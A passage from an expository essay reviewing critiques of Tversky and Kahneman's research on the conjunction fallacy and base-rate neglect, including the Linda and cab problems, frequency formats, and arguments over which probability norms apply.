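The same reading explains very little in an experiment with doctors. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 specialists in internal medicine problems such as the case of a woman with a blood clot in her lung. The doctors ranked her possible symptoms, which included partial paralysis, a rare symptom of this condition, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical one. When doctors compared the two kinds of option directly, an average of 91 per cent across the problems ranked the combination above the rare symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors then asked whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one or one among others, 60 said one among others. In a discussion with a further 24 doctors, most seemed surprised and dismayed at their mistake.

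### Two other meanings of "and"

"And" doesn't always mean that both things are true of the same person. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, a friend who isn't a colleague can come. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, asked 59 people how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists". Each person then shaded the group they had in mind on a diagram of two overlapping circles. The 14 people (24 per cent) who shaded both circles estimated 59 women on average. The other 45 shaded the overlap and averaged 10, not significantly more than the 7 that a separate group estimated for bank tellers. This ambiguity can't explain the original result, as Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge, because the original statement was about one woman who "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

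"And" can also suggest a cause, as in "the lights were off and I couldn't see". In another of their experiments, 80 Berlin students compared two predictions. One was that smoking among German teenagers would fall by at least 15 per cent, and the other was that the tobacco tax would rise and teenage smoking would fall by that much. Sixty-four students chose the longer prediction. Of these, 35 (55 per cent) said that "and then", "and therefore" or an explicit statement of cause best described what they had understood. The other 29 chose the plain "and".

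Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people who hear a cause estimate the probability that smoking would fall if the tax went up. This conditional probability can be higher than the overall probability that smoking falls. In a follow-up with 49 people in each group, the average estimate was 26 per cent for "the tax rises and smoking falls" and 27 per cent for "smoking falls if the tax rises".

That fits their theory, but interpreting the statement causally isn't enough to make the answer correct. "The tax rises and therefore smoking falls" can be true only if smoking falls, so it too is no more probable than a fall in smoking. The answer is correct only if the person treated the tax rise as a supposition, not as part of the prediction. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, had already rejected this kind of defence, arguing that using the conditional probability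 in this way is simply how people make the error. This seems right if the person knew that the question was about both events, but wrong if they sincerely took it to be about what a tax rise would do. We can't distinguish these two cases from the similar averages.

### Bets, dice and blond Scandinavians

Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller, well below the 85 per cent who chose it when asked which statement was more probable. It is still the worse bet, because it pays only when a bet on "bank teller" would also pay. The researchers suggested that thinking about when each bet pays helped some people notice this, so removing an ambiguous word may not explain the whole fall.

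Their dice game also did without the word "and". A die had four green faces and two red ones, and the researchers would roll it 20 times. Students chose a sequence and won $25 if it appeared on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with an extra G at the front, so whenever it appears, the first appears too. Starting from any given roll, the chance of the first sequence is (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or about 0.8 per cent. The extra G multiplies this by another 2/3, giving about 0.5 per cent. But the second sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money chose it. With imaginary money the figure was 62 per cent.

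Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite a suggestion that people may have been betting on the number of reds and greens and ignoring their order. Two greens in six rolls are about twice as likely as one green in five (8.2 against 4.1 per cent). Ignoring order is a strained way to read a question about a "sequence", though some people may have done it. More importantly, few players seem to have noticed that one sequence contained the other. When the researchers spelled out the argument to 88 other students, 76 per cent accepted it. So most people who lose money on this bet probably know the relevant principle but fail to see that it applies.

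Tentori and her colleagues tried to block several misreadings. They asked people to imagine 100 Scandinavians picked at random and say which group would be the largest: those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, or those with blond hair but not blue eyes. They didn't mention probability, and the third option made it odd to read "blond hair" as "blond hair without blue eyes". According to Hertwig and colleagues, 46 per cent still chose blond hair and blue eyes, and 61 per cent chose one of the two combinations.

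Hertwig and colleagues then asked 76 people at a summer camp in Sweden to estimate the size of each group instead of choosing the largest. Only 11 per cent of the comparisons broke the conjunction rule. Hertwig and colleagues accept that this doesn't overturn the earlier result, since choosing and estimating are different tasks. The average estimates were also inconsistent in another way. People estimated that 40 of the 100 had blond hair and blue eyes and 30 had blond hair without blue eyes, which makes 70 blond people, but they put the total at 56.

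In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson told people explicitly that a bet on two events would pay only if both happened. Participants could divide their money between an event, the event together with a second one, and the event without the second one. If the event happens, someone who bet $10 on it has the full $10 on a winning bet, while someone who split the money equally between the two combinations has only $5 on one. Hertwig and colleagues report an average violation rate of 76 per cent by the strict standard that nobody should put any money on the combinations. They found that people put significantly more money on a combination than on the event itself in only 4 of 10 comparisons.

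Tentori and Crupi (2011) continued the argument over "and" in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*. They used Hertwig's own method to check how people understood the word, and their two experiments contradicted his results. They concluded that none of the techniques for controlling misreadings had eliminated the conjunction fallacy, although they credited the critics with improving the experiments.

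Carelessness is another possible explanation, and there is some evidence for it. Charness, Karni and Levin found that small incentives reduced errors in the Linda problem, and that letting people consult one another reduced them much further. But *The Conjunction Effect* reports experiments in which a substantial number of people made the error even when they received incentives and feedback for correct answers. They also made it when there was no description to mislead them.

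### Asking how many

Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that the most effective change is to ask for counts instead of percentages. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these, 65 per cent mistakenly gave a higher figure for the second question. When the survey covered 100 men and the questions asked how many fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25 per cent. It dropped to 11 per cent among 360 respondents who also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the combination.

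The researchers thought counting individuals helps people picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the main reason was the wording, because "how many" has a much clearer meaning than "probable". Of 55 paraphrases of "frequency" they collected, 54 were mathematical. None of 20 students broke the rule when estimating how many of 200 women like Linda belonged to each group, and 3 of 23 did in a second test. Errors stayed low, at 16 per cent, when the question left out the number of women. They rose to 67 per cent when subjects were told there were 200 women but had to estimate the probability that one of them, drawn at random, was a bank teller or a feminist bank teller.

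This is good evidence that the wording matters in the Linda problem, but ambiguous wording can't explain the errors in the heart-attack survey. "What percentage of the men" is no more ambiguous than "how many of the 100 men", and 65 per cent of the people asked for a percentage still got it wrong. To check whether these people had estimated a conditional probability by mistake, the researchers asked another group what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. The average answer was 59 per cent, compared with 45 per cent among those who had made the error, so those people weren't simply answering the conditional question. Some of the improvement from asking "how many" must come from making the problem easier to think about.

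Results like these led Gigerenzer to claim that such errors disappear once researchers distinguish single cases from frequencies. (Whether probability applies to single cases at all is a separate dispute.) But the type of answer subjects give also matters. In an earlier experiment by Hertwig, 21 of 25 people broke the rule when they ranked groups of women by frequency, although some may have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group.

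### When nobody sees both options

In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer with an experiment in which three groups of students imagined 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. One group estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists", and 64 per cent of that group followed the conjunction rule, estimating no more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. The other two groups each estimated only one of these numbers, along with the number of high school teachers, and the typical estimate was higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. The frequency wording seemed to help only when people could compare the two categories.

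Hertwig suspected the word "and" again. He repeated the comparison in Munich with groups of 30, who on average estimated 132 bank tellers, 337 "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". To settle the matter, he and Kahneman designed a set of experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, called this an adversarial collaboration. Each student judged one of the phrases below, sometimes along with filler items such as high school teachers. The figures are average estimates out of 100 women like Linda:

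| Phrase | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Clearer wording made the effect disappear when there were no fillers, as Hertwig had predicted, but the effect came back when fillers were included, as Kahneman had predicted. Neither had expected the fillers to matter so much. Kahneman suggested that comparing categories encourages people to think of a typical member, while a single question gets them to analyse the words. Hertwig pointed out that with five fillers the estimate for bank tellers had dropped, while the estimate for the clearer combination had hardly changed. He accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted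 that they had found conditions in which people don't rely on resemblance.

They still disagreed about whether a difference between groups shows that anybody has made a mistake. No student in the separate groups judged both categories, so none contradicted themselves. Hertwig called such comparisons "strange animals" and cited work by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who had one group rate how large the number 9 is and another rate 221. The first group gave the higher rating, presumably because people compared 9 with other single digits. It would be silly to conclude that they believed 9 to be larger than 221.

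Birnbaum's example is less damaging when people estimate a number of women, because "23 out of 100" means the same in both groups. There can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, so if one group's average is 14 and the other's is 23, at least one average is wrong. The experiment doesn't show which average or which students were wrong, or whether the students would have broken the rule if they had seen both questions. It therefore shows that some estimates are inaccurate, but not that any individual holds inconsistent beliefs.

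People estimate word frequencies more consistently when they see both categories. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has N as its sixth letter, so the "ing" words can't outnumber the seven-letter words with N in sixth place. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked separate groups how many words of each kind to expect in 2,000 words of a novel, and the median estimates were 300 for "ing" and 50 for N in sixth place. When one group answered both questions, the medians were 150 and 250, and only 26 per cent of people gave the higher estimate for "ing".

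Tversky and Kahneman defended showing each option to a separate group because life rarely presents both together. In 1982 they asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 per cent. Some in the second group may have thought they were being asked how likely a break would be if Russia invaded. But someone planning for a crisis normally reads one scenario at a time, without a less detailed version beside it to prompt a correction.

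### How much of the error remains

Misunderstanding probably accounts for between a third and a half of the errors in the original Linda problem. Spelling out what "bank teller" means, or replacing the question with a bet, lowers the error rate from over 80 per cent to about 56 or 57 per cent. When Dulany and Hilton asked people what they had understood, half of the apparent errors no longer counted as errors. The range is rough because a bet also makes the rule easier to notice, and people's reports of what they understood may be unreliable. Error rates are much lower when the problem uses frequencies, but clearing up misunderstandings can't explain all of that drop, because the heart-attack survey shows that numbers help even when the original wording is clear.

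That leaves a real error to explain. Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation*, argue that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports a statement when they should be judging how probable it is. Suppose that before reading about Linda you gave her a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller and a 1 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller, and that the sketch changes these to 3 and 2 per cent. The sketch has made "bank teller" less likely and "feminist bank teller" twice as likely, but "bank teller" is still more probable. The philosopher Isaac Levi had used a similar idea to defend people's answers, arguing that they might reasonably think the question was about support. So a person who responds to support may be misjudging probability, or may have misunderstood the question.

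Other researchers have used the mathematics of quantum theory to model these judgements. Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, argue that existing findings either contradict this approach or give it only limited support.

Costello and Watts (2017) propose that people follow probability theory but make random errors. People estimate a probability by counting cases in memory, with a chance d of misreading each one. The average estimate for an event with true probability P is then (1 − 2d)P + d, which is too high when P is low. Combinations are harder to judge, so d can be larger for them. Suppose d is 10 per cent for a single event and 15 per cent for a combination. An event with a true probability of 5 per cent then gets an average estimate of 14 per cent, and a combination with a true probability of 4 per cent gets about 18 per cent.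 The model can explain why people often wrongly rank the combination higher when the two true probabilities are close together, and rarely do so when they are far apart. It accounts less well for the 65 per cent of students who read both arguments about Linda and preferred the one from resemblance, since they weren't estimating anything from memory.

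## Whether the chosen rule fits the problem

The conjunction rule applies whatever the facts about Linda are, but Bayes's rule requires a starting probability and the reliability of the evidence. Critics argue that the researchers settled on these figures too quickly and then marked people wrong for not using them.

The main example is a problem about a hit-and-run accident at night. A city has two cab companies, Green and Blue. Green runs 85 per cent of the cabs and Blue runs 15 per cent. A witness says that the cab in the accident was Blue. When a court tests the witness under the same conditions, the witness identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. Subjects have to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue.

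Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, derive the textbook answer from the odds. Before the witness speaks, the odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85. A report of "Blue" is four times as likely if the cab was Blue (80 per cent) as if it was Green (20 per cent), so

15/85 × 80/20 = 12/17,

and 12 ÷ (12 + 17) is about 0.41. Counting cases leads to the same place. Suppose that in 100 such accidents 15 cabs are Blue and 85 are Green. The witness calls 12 of the Blue cabs Blue, but also 17 of the Green ones. Only 12 of the 29 reports of a Blue cab are correct, so the cab was probably Green.

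Subjects typically answer 80 per cent, which is the reliability of the witness. Tversky and Kahneman call this base-rate neglect, meaning that people ignore the base rate or give it far too little weight. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, distinguish this description from the term "base-rate fallacy", which adds that people ought to have used the base rate. People who neglect the base rate therefore commit a fallacy only if they ought to have used it.

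### Which cabs count

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that the share of Blue cabs in the city may not be the relevant base rate. The question is about cabs that hit someone at night and drive off, and the problem doesn't give the share of those that are Blue. Perhaps Blue cabs work mostly at night, or have worse drivers. If a Blue cab is twice as likely as a Green one to be in such an accident, the starting odds become 30 to 85 and the answer rises to 59 per cent. *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996), a commentary on this research, makes the more general point that people who don't use a base rate as the experimenter does may have in mind a different reference class, the group of cases to which they think this one belongs.

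Levi's objection shows that 41 per cent isn't the only possible answer, but 80 per cent is harder to justify. That answer would require a Blue cab to be almost six times as likely as a Green one to be in the accident, and nothing in the problem suggests this. Not knowing which company has the worse drivers doesn't justify treating the two as equally likely to be responsible when one has nearly six times as many cabs.

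Subjects also seem to have thought the share of cabs relevant, since almost everyone answered 15 per cent when Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness. A defender of Levi could say that people who have to produce a number will use the only one they have. But if subjects did accept 15 per cent as a starting point, and accepted what the court found about the witness, they should have arrived at 41 per cent.

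Another version of the problem addresses Levi's objection. The two companies are roughly equal in size, but 85 per cent of cab accidents involve Green cabs. The textbook answer is still 41 per cent. Subjects' answers varied widely, with a median of 60 per cent, about halfway between the witness's reliability and the textbook answer.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the change by distinguishing causal from incidental base rates. A high accident rate suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers, that makes any particular Green cab more likely to have an accident, whereas the number of cabs on the road does not. They cite a similar result from Icek Ajzen, who asked people to judge whether a student had passed an exam. In one version, he told them either that 75 per cent of the class had passed or that 75 per cent had failed, which suggests an easy or a hard exam. Switching between the two moved the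 average judgement by 34 percentage points. In the other version, a psychologist had deliberately picked a sample in which 75 per cent had passed or 75 per cent had failed, and the effect was only 12 points. Tversky and Kahneman thought both kinds of figure should have had roughly the same effect.

The statistics blog post *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs* discusses Kahneman's later remark that the two cab problems are "mathematically indistinguishable". The calculations are the same only if Green and Blue cabs are equally accident-prone in the first version, which readers have to assume. People who gave the accident figures more weight were therefore responding partly to a real difference in relevance, which they may have noticed through causal thinking.

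### A witness who expects Green cabs

In 1983 Michael Birnbaum questioned the other half of the calculation, the witness's error rates. A witness's errors depend partly on what the witness expects to see, so the error rates from the court's test may not hold on the street. In an earlier wording of the problem, the court tested the witness on a sample in which half the cabs were Blue, although only 15 per cent of the city's cabs are.

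Birnbaum used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Each cab gives the witness an impression of blueness. Blue cabs make a stronger impression on average, but in poor light the impressions from Blue and Green cabs overlap. The witness says "Blue" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. With a higher cut-off, the witness calls fewer Green cabs Blue but misses more Blue ones.

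A simple version of the model shows how much this matters. It assumes that the impressions from each colour follow bell curves of equal width, with distances measured in standard deviations.

1. In the court's test the witness is right about 80 per cent of each colour. The cut-off must then lie midway between the two averages, 0.84 from each, so the averages are 1.68 apart.
2. On the street there are 85 Green cabs for every 15 Blue ones. To make the fewest errors, the witness should say "Blue" only when the impression is at least 85/15, or 5.67, times as likely to come from a Blue cab as from a Green one.
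3. For these curves, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.68 times the distance from the midpoint. The logarithm of 5.67 is 1.73, so the cut-off has to move up by 1.73 ÷ 1.68, or 1.03.
4. The new cut-off is 1.87 above the Green average and 0.19 above the Blue average. About 3 per cent of Green cabs and 42.5 per cent of Blue cabs exceed it.

Out of 1,000 cabs, this witness calls 64 of the 150 Blue cabs and 26 of the 850 Green cabs Blue. A report of "Blue" is then right in 64 of 90 cases, or 71 per cent.

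Moving the cut-off is also sensible. A witness who moves it makes 112 mistakes in 1,000, compared with 200 for a witness who keeps the error rates from the test and 150 for someone who always says "Green".

According to *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* (Gigerenzer, 2001), Birnbaum's analysis gives answers from 20 to 80 per cent, depending on what the witness knew about the city's cabs and how the witness set the cut-off. The 71 per cent is towards the top of that range. In the simple model, the answer drops to 20 per cent only with a much odder witness, one who calls about 70 per cent of Green cabs Blue.

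Tversky and Kahneman's later wording closes most of this gap by specifying that the witness was tested under the same circumstances as the accident and was 80 per cent accurate for each colour. If those error rates held on the night, the answer is 41 per cent whatever the witness was thinking. In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, the philosopher Peter Vranas (2000) discusses a remaining difficulty that Gigerenzer and David Murray had raised. A witness who has already testified "Blue" can be wrong only by having mistaken a Green cab for a Blue one, and so may take special care in court to avoid that mistake. Vranas accepts that the textbook answer assumes this didn't happen. But such a witness would have been less careful on the night than in court, which pushes the answer below 41 per cent, further from what subjects say.

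Birnbaum's argument is a good criticism of the standard answer but a weaker defence of the subjects. If they had been thinking about the witness's cut-off for saying "Blue", they should have cared how the court ran its test, yet Tversky and Kahneman report very consistent answers across slightly different versions of the problem. Another group had to estimate how likely the witness was to report a Blue cab. Their typical answer was 15 per cent, the share of Blue cabs, which matches neither the textbook answer of 29 per cent nor the 9 per cent expected from a witness who minimised errors.

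The version with accident rates avoids both Birnbaum's and Levi's difficulties. When the companies are equal in size, a witness has no reason to expect one colour more than the other, so the error rates from the test should hold. This version has the best claim of the cab problems to a single correct answer, and its median answer of 60 per cent is 19 points too high, compared with 39 points in the original version.

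Maya Bar-Hillel removed the human witness, so a witness's expectations could not affect the evidence. In her version the evidence was that the cab had an intercom, a device four times as common in one company's cabs as in the other's. The median answer was 48 per cent. She argued that evidence about intercoms is less specific than an eyewitness's identification, so it doesn't lead people to disregard the base rate. Subjects may also have had views about witnesses that the experimenters hadn't considered, but the result doesn't show what those views were.

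### Sketches drawn from an urn

The engineers-and-lawyers experiment depends on a different assumption, that the personality sketches were drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. Some subjects heard that 30 of the 100 were engineers and others heard that 70 were, but both groups gave nearly the same answers when asked how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer. The number of engineers matters only if the sketches were drawn at random. Kahneman and Tversky told their subjects that they were, but had made the sketches up.

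Gigerenzer and colleagues doubted that people would notice a passing mention of random choice, because they rarely guess the profession of someone picked at random. Their example is a television programme in which a panel guesses a guest's job. The producers choose the guests, so a panellist who started from how common each job is would do badly.

They repeated the experiment with 97 students in Konstanz. Half read that the sketches had been chosen at random, as in the original. The others saw ten sheets of paper marked E or L in the stated proportions, watched the experimenter fold them and drop them into an urn, and drew one themselves. They did this six times with six urns. (Every sheet in an urn secretly carried the same sketch, so that all the students would judge the same six people.)

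| Result | Students told of random choice | Students who drew the sketches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average difference between the 30 and 70 per cent groups | 9.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Further difference needed to match Bayes's rule | 18.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Difference for Dick, the uninformative sketch | 1.2 points | 17.8 points |
| Students who reported judging by resemblance alone | 26% | 14% |

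Drawing the sketches made people use the base rates more. On the researchers' own index, where 0 means complete neglect and 1 means full agreement with Bayes's rule, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.63. Gigerenzer later overstated this result when he wrote that base-rate neglect had disappeared. Defenders of the original finding replied, correctly, that people still gave the base rates too little weight.

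Even the students who only read about random choice showed about twice the 5-point effect that Kahneman and Tversky had found. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to their sketches. Four of the six were real descriptions, written by friends of the people described, and they were less stereotyped than the invented ones. When a sketch is strongly stereotyped, the base rate makes little difference to the correct answer. Suppose that 70 per cent of engineers and 40 per cent of lawyers fit a sketch. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the person is an engineer is 80 per cent when there are 70 engineers and 43 per cent when there are 30, a difference of 37 points. If the figures are 95 and 3 per cent, the two answers are 99 and 93 per cent, and even a perfect reasoner would show a difference of only 6 points.

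That can't explain the result for Dick, whose sketch should have left the full 40 points between the groups. Other studies of the same sketch found differences ranging from zero to 37 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that the order of the sketches was responsible, because people who read a vivid stereotype first may learn to look for clues about character. Their own data for the students who read about Dick first tended to support this, but each condition had only four such students. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledged that most studies of uninformative sketches found that people gave the base rate less weight but did not ignore it completely.

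The instructions may have made the problem worse by telling subjects that a panel of experts had done the same task very accurately, and by offering a bonus for answers close to the experts'. Gigerenzer and Murray argued that subjects could reasonably infer that the sketches were very informative to anyone able to interpret them. Vranas replied that this explains why subjects ignored the base rate but doesn't justify ignoring it. This reply seems too strict. If the instructions gave subjects good reason to think that Dick's sketch contained real clues, their mistake was to trust the experimenters. They still shouldn't have ignored the base rate, however, since even strong evidence has to be combined with it.

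People did much better with a familiar subject. In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues told students how many of 34 games a German football team had won in a season, and gave them the half-time score of one of those games, picked at random. The students then judged the probability that the team had won that game. Their answers were indistinguishable from what Bayes's rule predicts. The researchers didn't specify how much a half-time lead raises the chance of winning, so the students could be fairly wrong about that and still fit the predicted pattern. But the students did combine the season record with the half-time score, which somebody who judged only by resemblance would not have done.

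### Patients, tests and counts

The disease problem similarly gives a rate of 1 in 1,000 but leaves out whether the person who tested positive was chosen at random. Gigerenzer points out that doctors mostly test people who come to them with symptoms. If 10 per cent of the people a doctor tests have the disease, the answer rises from 2 per cent to about 69 per cent. The most common answer, 95 per cent, is what Bayes's rule gives if, before the test, the person is as likely to have the disease as not.

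The wording of the problem counts against this defence. Readers are told to assume that they know nothing about the person's symptoms or signs, which removes the obvious reason for a starting probability above 1 in 1,000. A starting probability of 50 per cent for a rare disease would be strange even in a clinic.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby tested how much the missing information matters. Only 12 per cent of 25 Stanford students gave the Bayesian answer to the original problem. A new version described a random sample of 1,000 Americans, picked by lottery, and stated that the test detects every case. It also gave all the figures as counts and asked how many of the people who test positive have the disease. On this version, 76 per cent of 50 students answered correctly, and 92 per cent of 25 did when they first marked the sick people and the positive tests on a grid of squares. After testing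 further versions, Cosmides and Tooby concluded that most of the improvement came from the counts and less from the added information. Unstated assumptions therefore account for only part of the poor result with the original problem.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) studied these counts, which they later called natural frequencies, more systematically. A natural frequency is a count that comes from following one group of people and sorting them, with no adjustment to make the subgroups the same size. Take a screening test for breast cancer. With percentages, a woman learns that 1 per cent of women have the disease, that the test detects 80 per cent of cases, and that 9.6 per cent of healthy women also test positive. To find out what a positive result means, she has to work out

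(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

With natural frequencies, she learns that 10 out of every 1,000 women have the disease and 8 of them test positive, while 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. She then only has to see that 8 of the 103 women with positive results are ill, which is again about 7.8 per cent. The counts already include the base rate, since healthy women far outnumber ill women and therefore produce most of the positive results.

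In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) reports that this format roughly tripled the share of Bayesian answers, to about half. Turning probabilities into percentages of people doesn't have the same effect, because the reader still has to multiply by the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky had objected that frequencies were no cure for base-rate neglect, and Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed every kind of frequency would help.

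Later research found much lower rates of success. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that on average about 24 per cent of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with about 4 per cent with probabilities.

These experiments make it harder to reject Bayes's rule as the standard. Gigerenzer and his colleagues counted an answer as correct when it agreed with that rule. Their results suggest that many people given percentages get the arithmetic wrong, or don't see what arithmetic is needed, rather than following a different and equally good rule.

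### Probabilities of single events

Gigerenzer's most radical objection was that many statisticians would refuse to answer the original questions. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases, so a single case has no probability. Richard von Mises, a founder of this view, wrote that the probability of death for one particular person "has no meaning at all for us". On this view, people who give odd answers about one cab, one patient or Linda have not broken any law of probability.

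In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism", because it leaves no standard for judging what people believe about single events. They pointed out that most people would accept that someone is more likely to die within a year than within a week. Gigerenzer answered that a sensible person might say the opposite about a patient close to death, taking the question to compare the next week with the rest of the year. But that person has read "within a year" as excluding the first week, and the answer is wrong once it is clear that the year includes it.

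He had a better reply to their remark that the public doesn't share statisticians' doubts about assigning probabilities to single events. If the experiments are meant to show that ordinary intuitions about probability are unreliable, it is odd to use those intuitions to defend the standard.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of the research the objection applied to. Kahneman and Tversky said that only 2 of the 12 biases in their 1974 article concerned the probability of single events. Gigerenzer counted 13 biases, 5 of which involved some example of a single-event probability. His broader criterion probably explains part of the difference. On either count, the objection does not apply to most of the biases, or to the letter question.

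The label "agnosticism" doesn't fit Gigerenzer's view, which Vranas reconstructs as a claim about the burden of proof. On this reading, psychologists who judge people's beliefs about single events by the laws of probability ought to argue for doing so, since so many statisticians are frequentists. Gigerenzer told Vranas that he didn't mean that frequentism is true or that no standards apply to single events, and in 2001 he called such descriptions of his view "nonsense".

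Vranas thinks frequentism creates no such burden. People are more or less confident that a particular cab was Blue, and these degrees of confidence can obey the same mathematical laws as frequencies. A frequentist may decline to call them probabilities, but that is a dispute about a word. Even if exact degrees of confidence made no sense, it would still be unreasonable, for example, to be highly confident both that the cab was Blue and that it wasn't.

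Gigerenzer replied with a story about a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. Many of them thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist had meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, and patients who heard it in that form were less anxious. Gigerenzer concluded that statements about single events are easy to misunderstand because they don't specify a reference class. Vranas, in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, maintained that such statements make sense and are unambiguous without one.

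The story contains good advice for doctors, but it doesn't show that single events have no probabilities. The patients were unsure what "a sexual problem" referred to, and the psychiatrist could have removed the doubt by saying "a 30 to 50 per cent chance of having any sexual problem while you take this drug". The single-event objection also does little to defend the subjects' answers in the cab experiment, because one can ask instead how many of 100 cabs that the witness calls Blue really are Blue. Any frequentist will accept that question, and given the same assumptions, the answer is 41.

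### Several defensible answers

Gigerenzer's other charge is that the programme's norms are "content-blind". He says a practising statistician works out which assumptions suit a problem and then builds a model, whereas Kahneman and Tversky started from a rule and added a story afterwards, on the view that only the structure of the problem matters. He compares Birnbaum, who began with how eyewitnesses behave, with Tversky and Kahneman, who put the three percentages into Bayes's rule.

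Vranas agrees that nobody should apply a statistical rule without checking that its assumptions hold, but he distinguishes two kinds of rule. Some, such as the conjunction rule, require only that a person's degrees of confidence be consistent with one another, and they hold whatever the subject matter. Others specify how confident to be on given evidence. For example, someone who draws a ball from an urn with two black balls and three white ones should be 40 per cent confident that it is black, assuming the draw is random. The charge of content-blindness is serious for the second kind, which includes the step from "15 per cent of cabs are Blue" to a starting probability of 15 per cent. For the first kind, the charge mostly depends on whether people understood the question.

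The answer to the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show, depends on an unstated assumption about how the host behaves. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door, reveals a goat, and offers a switch to the remaining door. If the host knows where the car is and always does this, switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three. If he makes the offer only to contestants who have already picked the car, switching always loses. Bayes's rule is the right rule in both cases, but it supports switching in the first and staying in the second. Gigerenzer notes that the real Monty Hall didn't always make the offer.

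Gigerenzer has also argued that statistics "does not speak with one voice", since rival schools use different methods. Philosophers still argue about whether classical statistics, which judges a test by its error rates, itself commits the base-rate fallacy. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) defends the classical side against one version of the charge. But this dispute doesn't justify the answer of 80 per cent. A classical statistician can report that the witness is wrong about 20 per cent of the cabs of each colour. That error rate describes the witness, and getting from it to the probability that this cab was Blue requires a starting probability.

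Bayesians also disagree among themselves. Strict subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti let people start from any probability, as long as their judgements are consistent. On this view, someone who thought the two companies equally likely to be involved would be right to answer 80 per cent. The answers people gave when the problem left out the witness suggest that few thought so.

Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, appeals to Leonard Savage, who formalised the theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Savage thought that his theory applied only to "small worlds", where one knows every possible outcome in advance. This limits how far the theory can serve as a standard for people's choices in everyday life, but it matters less in a problem with two colours of cab and three percentages, provided that the problem includes all the information needed for the calculation.

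The claim that no norm applies to these problems is therefore weak, and Gigerenzer himself denies holding it. The claim that several conflicting norms apply is better, but it needs restating. Vranas points out that Birnbaum said only that one needs a theory of how witnesses judge to infer a witness's accuracy on the street from the court's test, not that different norms apply to the cab problem. Levi and Birnbaum showed that a single norm gives different answers under different reasonable assumptions. This version of the objection is strong because it requires no unusual view of probability, and a researcher who accepts Bayes's rule has to accept it too.

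It also implies that researchers should state the missing assumptions or ask subjects what they assumed. An answer of 80 per cent to the original cab problem doesn't show whether a person has thought about how witnesses behave or simply copied the witness's success rate.

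## Errors in the researchers' own statistics

Tversky and Kahneman's arithmetic in the cab problem was correct, so critics could question only the problem's assumptions. But a famous study of streaks in basketball contained a calculation error that went uncorrected for thirty years.

Most basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief in 1985. The 100 fans they surveyed expected a player who makes 50 per cent of shots overall to make 61 per cent after a hit and 42 per cent after a miss. The researchers looked for such an effect in the records of two professional teams and found none.

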